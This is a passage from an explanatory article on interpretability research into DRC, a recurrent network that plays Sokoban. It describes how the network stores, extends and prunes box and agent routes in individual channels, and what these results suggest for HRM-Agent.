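In most of these experiments, the researchers repeated the edit at every environment step, so the results do not show whether DRC would have kept the new plan by itself. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, using a level with one box and two equally good paths to it. Without an edit, the agent took three steps to the right, then turned back and went left. When they wrote one of the two paths into the hidden state only at the first environment step, the agent followed that path.

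This is a small version of the test with equally short routes. Nothing on the board favoured either path, so the agent's choice on the later moves must have come from information carried forward in its hidden state. However, the evidence comes from a single handmade level, and the unedited agent switched paths, which shows that a carried state does not guarantee consistent behaviour.

The inserted plan did not last when a better one was available. In a nearly empty level, the same researchers wrote a winding route for a box into the network's state during the first four moves. The agent followed it for those moves, then switched to a simpler route once the researchers stopped writing it in.

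Bush and colleagues had more success editing the agent's path than the box's route, while Taufeeque and colleagues found the opposite. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent deviate from its intended move at ordinary points in play, and counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. Box edits succeeded in 77.8% of cases and agent edits in 20.7%. The difference probably comes from the situations they tested. While the agent is pushing a box, the box's route determines where the agent goes, so the agent's own path matters mainly when it is walking freely, as it was in Bush and colleagues' levels.

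### Channels that mark future moves

A probe combines many numbers, so there is always some doubt about whether the network combines them in the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues removed much of that doubt by finding the plan in single channels. They inspected all 96 (three layers of 32) and sorted them by what they seemed to record:

| Channels | Number |
|---|---|
| Future pushes of boxes in one direction | 20 |
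| Future moves of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Future moves in several directions combined | 29 |
| The next move only | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The top three groups make up the 59 path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the agent is going to push a box right from there. The route shows up as a line of high numbers on the map, so researchers can see it without training a probe.

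The network draws that line using the kernels between these channels. Some respond to the observation and start short path segments next to boxes and targets. Others, the plan-extension kernels, lengthen the segments. One kind copies a high number to the next square in the same direction. Another passes it to a channel for a different direction, which makes the path turn. The kernels for going straight have larger weights, so paths tend to turn only where they cannot continue straight.

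Segments grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Bush and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their decoded arrows. The pattern makes sense in Sokoban because both ends of each route are visible from the start.

Obstacles produce negative numbers, and the same kernels that extend a path also carry these numbers back along it, erasing a blocked route starting from its far end. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative numbers at a wall positive in one large level, and the network then drew its route straight through the wall. They also searched 512 levels for places where part of a plan was fading next to a negative number. Making that number positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but only 48.9% in the channels for nearer moves, where negative numbers also have other uses, such as settling competition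 between directions.

When two directions are active on the same square, each direction's channel strengthens itself and weakens the others until one direction is left. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, the network normally picked one within a few environment steps. When the researchers deleted the kernels through which "down" and "right" inhibit each other, both routes stayed in the hidden state.

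### One small board

The board below is small enough to follow by hand. A is the agent, B the box, T the target and # a wall. Walls also run all round the edge.

```
.  .  .  .
A  B  .  .
.  .  #  .
.  .  #  T
```

The box can reach the target by going right twice and down twice. Going down first leads to a dead end. In a simplified version of DRC's method, with one channel per direction and paths that grow by one square per pass, the plan develops like this:

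```
start           after 2 passes    after 4 passes

.  .  .  .      .  .  .  .        .  .  .  .
.  +  .  .      .  +  →  ↓        .  →  →  ↓
.  .  #  ↓      .  ↓  #  ↓        .  .  #  ↓
.  .  #  T      .  x  #  T        .  .  #  T
```

An arrow shows which way the agent would push a box from that square. The plus sign marks the box's own square while "right" and "down" are both active there. The diagrams leave out segments that go up or left and soon disappear.

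At the start, the network has activated "right" and "down" at the box, and "down" on the square above the target. During the first pass, the paths right and down from the box each gain a square, and the path from the target grows upwards to the corner. During the second pass, the path to the right turns at the corner and joins the one from the target. The path down cannot continue because there are walls below and to the right of its last square, and that square receives a negative number (x).

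On the third pass, the negative number moves up one square and erases the arrow there. By the fourth pass, the number has weakened "down" at the box, while the completed route has strengthened "right", so "right" is now the stronger of the two and only one route remains.

The real network can extend a path faster than this, by several squares per environment step, because it has several channels for each direction, spread over three layers.

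The box's route leaves out the steps the agent takes between pushes. After two pushes to the right, the agent has to step up and then right to get above the box before it can push down. DRC's agent channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box, and extend their own paths to add these steps. The full sequence here is right, right, up, right, down, down. Separate channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square and spread it across the whole map, and the output network uses the result to select the action.

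After the agent's first push, the new observation shows the box one square further on, and DRC's input kernels respond by cancelling the entry for that push. The other three pushes stay in the carried state. Dang and Rawlinson believe this also happens in HRM-Agent.

### What the network carries between moves

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much DRC relies on this carried information by erasing what a group of channels had kept from earlier moves. They left the channels working, so the network could recompute them from the observation and the rest of its state.

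| Channels wiped | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row controls for the number of channels wiped, since wiping 59 might do more harm than wiping 37 whatever they contain. With equal numbers, wiping the path channels still did about four times as much harm. This is much better evidence that a plan lasts from move to move than a short distance between hidden states, because it identifies what the network has kept and shows that losing it harms performance. The agent still solved some levels with all 59 channels wiped, so it can rebuild part of its plan within one environment step.

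DRC also stores plans for different times separately. Suppose one box has to cross a square going right, and later another box has to cross the same square going down. A map with one arrow per square could not represent both pushes. If both were active in the ordinary short-term channels, they would compete and one would disappear. The network instead keeps the later push in long-term channels, which best predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead and are not part of this competition. Once the agent has made the earlier push, the later one moves into a short-term channel.

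Four more DRC networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same main parts. An automatic method found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in each, including long-term and short-term ones. All four had plan-extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions.

However, a network can hold a plan without carrying it from one move to the next. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a ResNet, a convolutional network that runs each layer once and keeps nothing between moves. The probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 84.5%, similar to DRC's. The ResNet computed its plan afresh from every observation, and the plan did not improve over successive moves as DRC's did. So if HRM-Agent stores routes, its reset variant might too.

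### The rivals that this evidence excludes

The decoded labels cover whole levels, and editing a later square changed earlier behaviour. A hidden state that held only the next move, or only four return estimates, could not produce these results.

Many squares in the decoded plans have the label "never" instead of an arrow, even though a box could reach a target from them. This is evidence against a best-move map, which would have an arrow on every such square. The probes could in principle have produced the routes by adding two distance maps, but Taufeeque and colleagues found the routes in individual channels without using a probe.

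Other experiments count against a value map. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial routes for a box already in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one still two, the network chose the shorter. It favoured the route that reached the target first and with the strongest activations, whereas an accurate value map would have favoured the shorter route both times.

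Bush and colleagues found something similar when they changed the walls during play. In five of the levels they show, a new wall blocked the planned route, and the agent found another route each time. In five others, removing a wall opened a shorter route. The agent switched to it in three and kept its old route in two. The researchers suspect that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. An up-to-date value map would have changed in all ten levels, but a stored route can remain after a shortcut opens. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

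A half-built plan resembles the set of squares reached by a search, because its segments spread outwards from boxes and targets. This resemblance ends once the plan is finished, when the unsuccessful branches are gone and a connected route remains. The steering experiments also rule out the possibility that the agent stores this route without using it. These results make DRC a clear case of a network that stores a plan in the strict sense.

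### Missing pieces of the plan

The decoded box routes don't show the order of the pushes. If the hidden state marks a route for each of four boxes, the arrows don't show which box goes first, or whether the agent should push one box halfway, push another and then return to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2024 paper. The long-term and short-term channels indicate rough timing, but not a full sequence.

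Another probe, trained to predict which box the agent would move next, reached an F1 score of 74.2%, so the state contains some information about the order in which the agent will move the boxes. Editing the state along that probe's direction rarely changed the agent's choice, with a success rate of 15.1% even in the most favourable comparison. How DRC decides when to switch between boxes remains unexplained.

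The order in which the agent moves the boxes can matter. In one training level, the agent pushed a box onto a target, took it off to make room for a second box, then removed the second to put back the first, and repeated this indefinitely. Each box had a sensible route, but the routes conflicted. Someone who saw only the arrows for one box at a time would not have predicted the failure.

The plans also contain mistakes. Bush and colleagues found that even when the plan in at least one layer would solve the level, the plans in the other layers often had errors. Most were a few wrong arrows in the agent's own path, usually where it was walking without pushing a box. The errors nearly always disappeared over later moves, but an overseer who relied on one layer at one moment could still get a wrong forecast.

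The numbers DRC uses to represent a path fade as the route gets longer, and beyond 10 to 15 squares the plan may not reach its destination. On one kind of zigzag level, the network failed on boards larger than 15 by 15. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, and the network could then solve the same pattern on boards up to 25 by 25. The success of this repair is good evidence that they understand the mechanism, although 21 of the channels still have no clear meaning.

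### From Sokoban to HRM-Agent

DRC makes Dang and Rawlinson's hypothesis more credible because it shows that reinforcement learning can produce a stored route without explicitly training for one. It doesn't follow that HRM-Agent has learned to store a route.

Planning ahead matters more in Sokoban than in HRM-Agent's environment, because a bad push can be irreversible and a simple map of distances is not enough. A Sokoban board also changes only when the agent acts, so a good plan keeps working. HRM-Agent's doors open and close at random, which makes a detailed plan less valuable the further ahead it reaches.

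Training may matter too. Taufeeque and colleagues trained DRC on stretches of 20 moves. In the usual form of this method, an error in one move can correct what the network stores several moves earlier, so training can directly reward storing something for later. HRM-Agent's training cannot do this, because Dang and Rawlinson stop corrections from passing between environment steps.

DRC's design also makes a plan unusually easy to find. Each layer is a stack of maps, and every update works mainly on neighbouring squares, so the network would naturally store a push at the square where it will happen and build routes square by square. Bush and colleagues chose their labels with this in mind. The ResNet has the same grid layout, so finding a plan there does not show that the method would work on a very different network.

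The same probes are still worth trying on HRM-Agent, but a negative result would not rule out a stored route. HRM-Agent is a transformer, so it does not need to extend a route through neighbouring squares. It could store the whole route at the agent's own position or spread it over many cells, where square-by-square probes might miss it. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer might learn a different algorithm.
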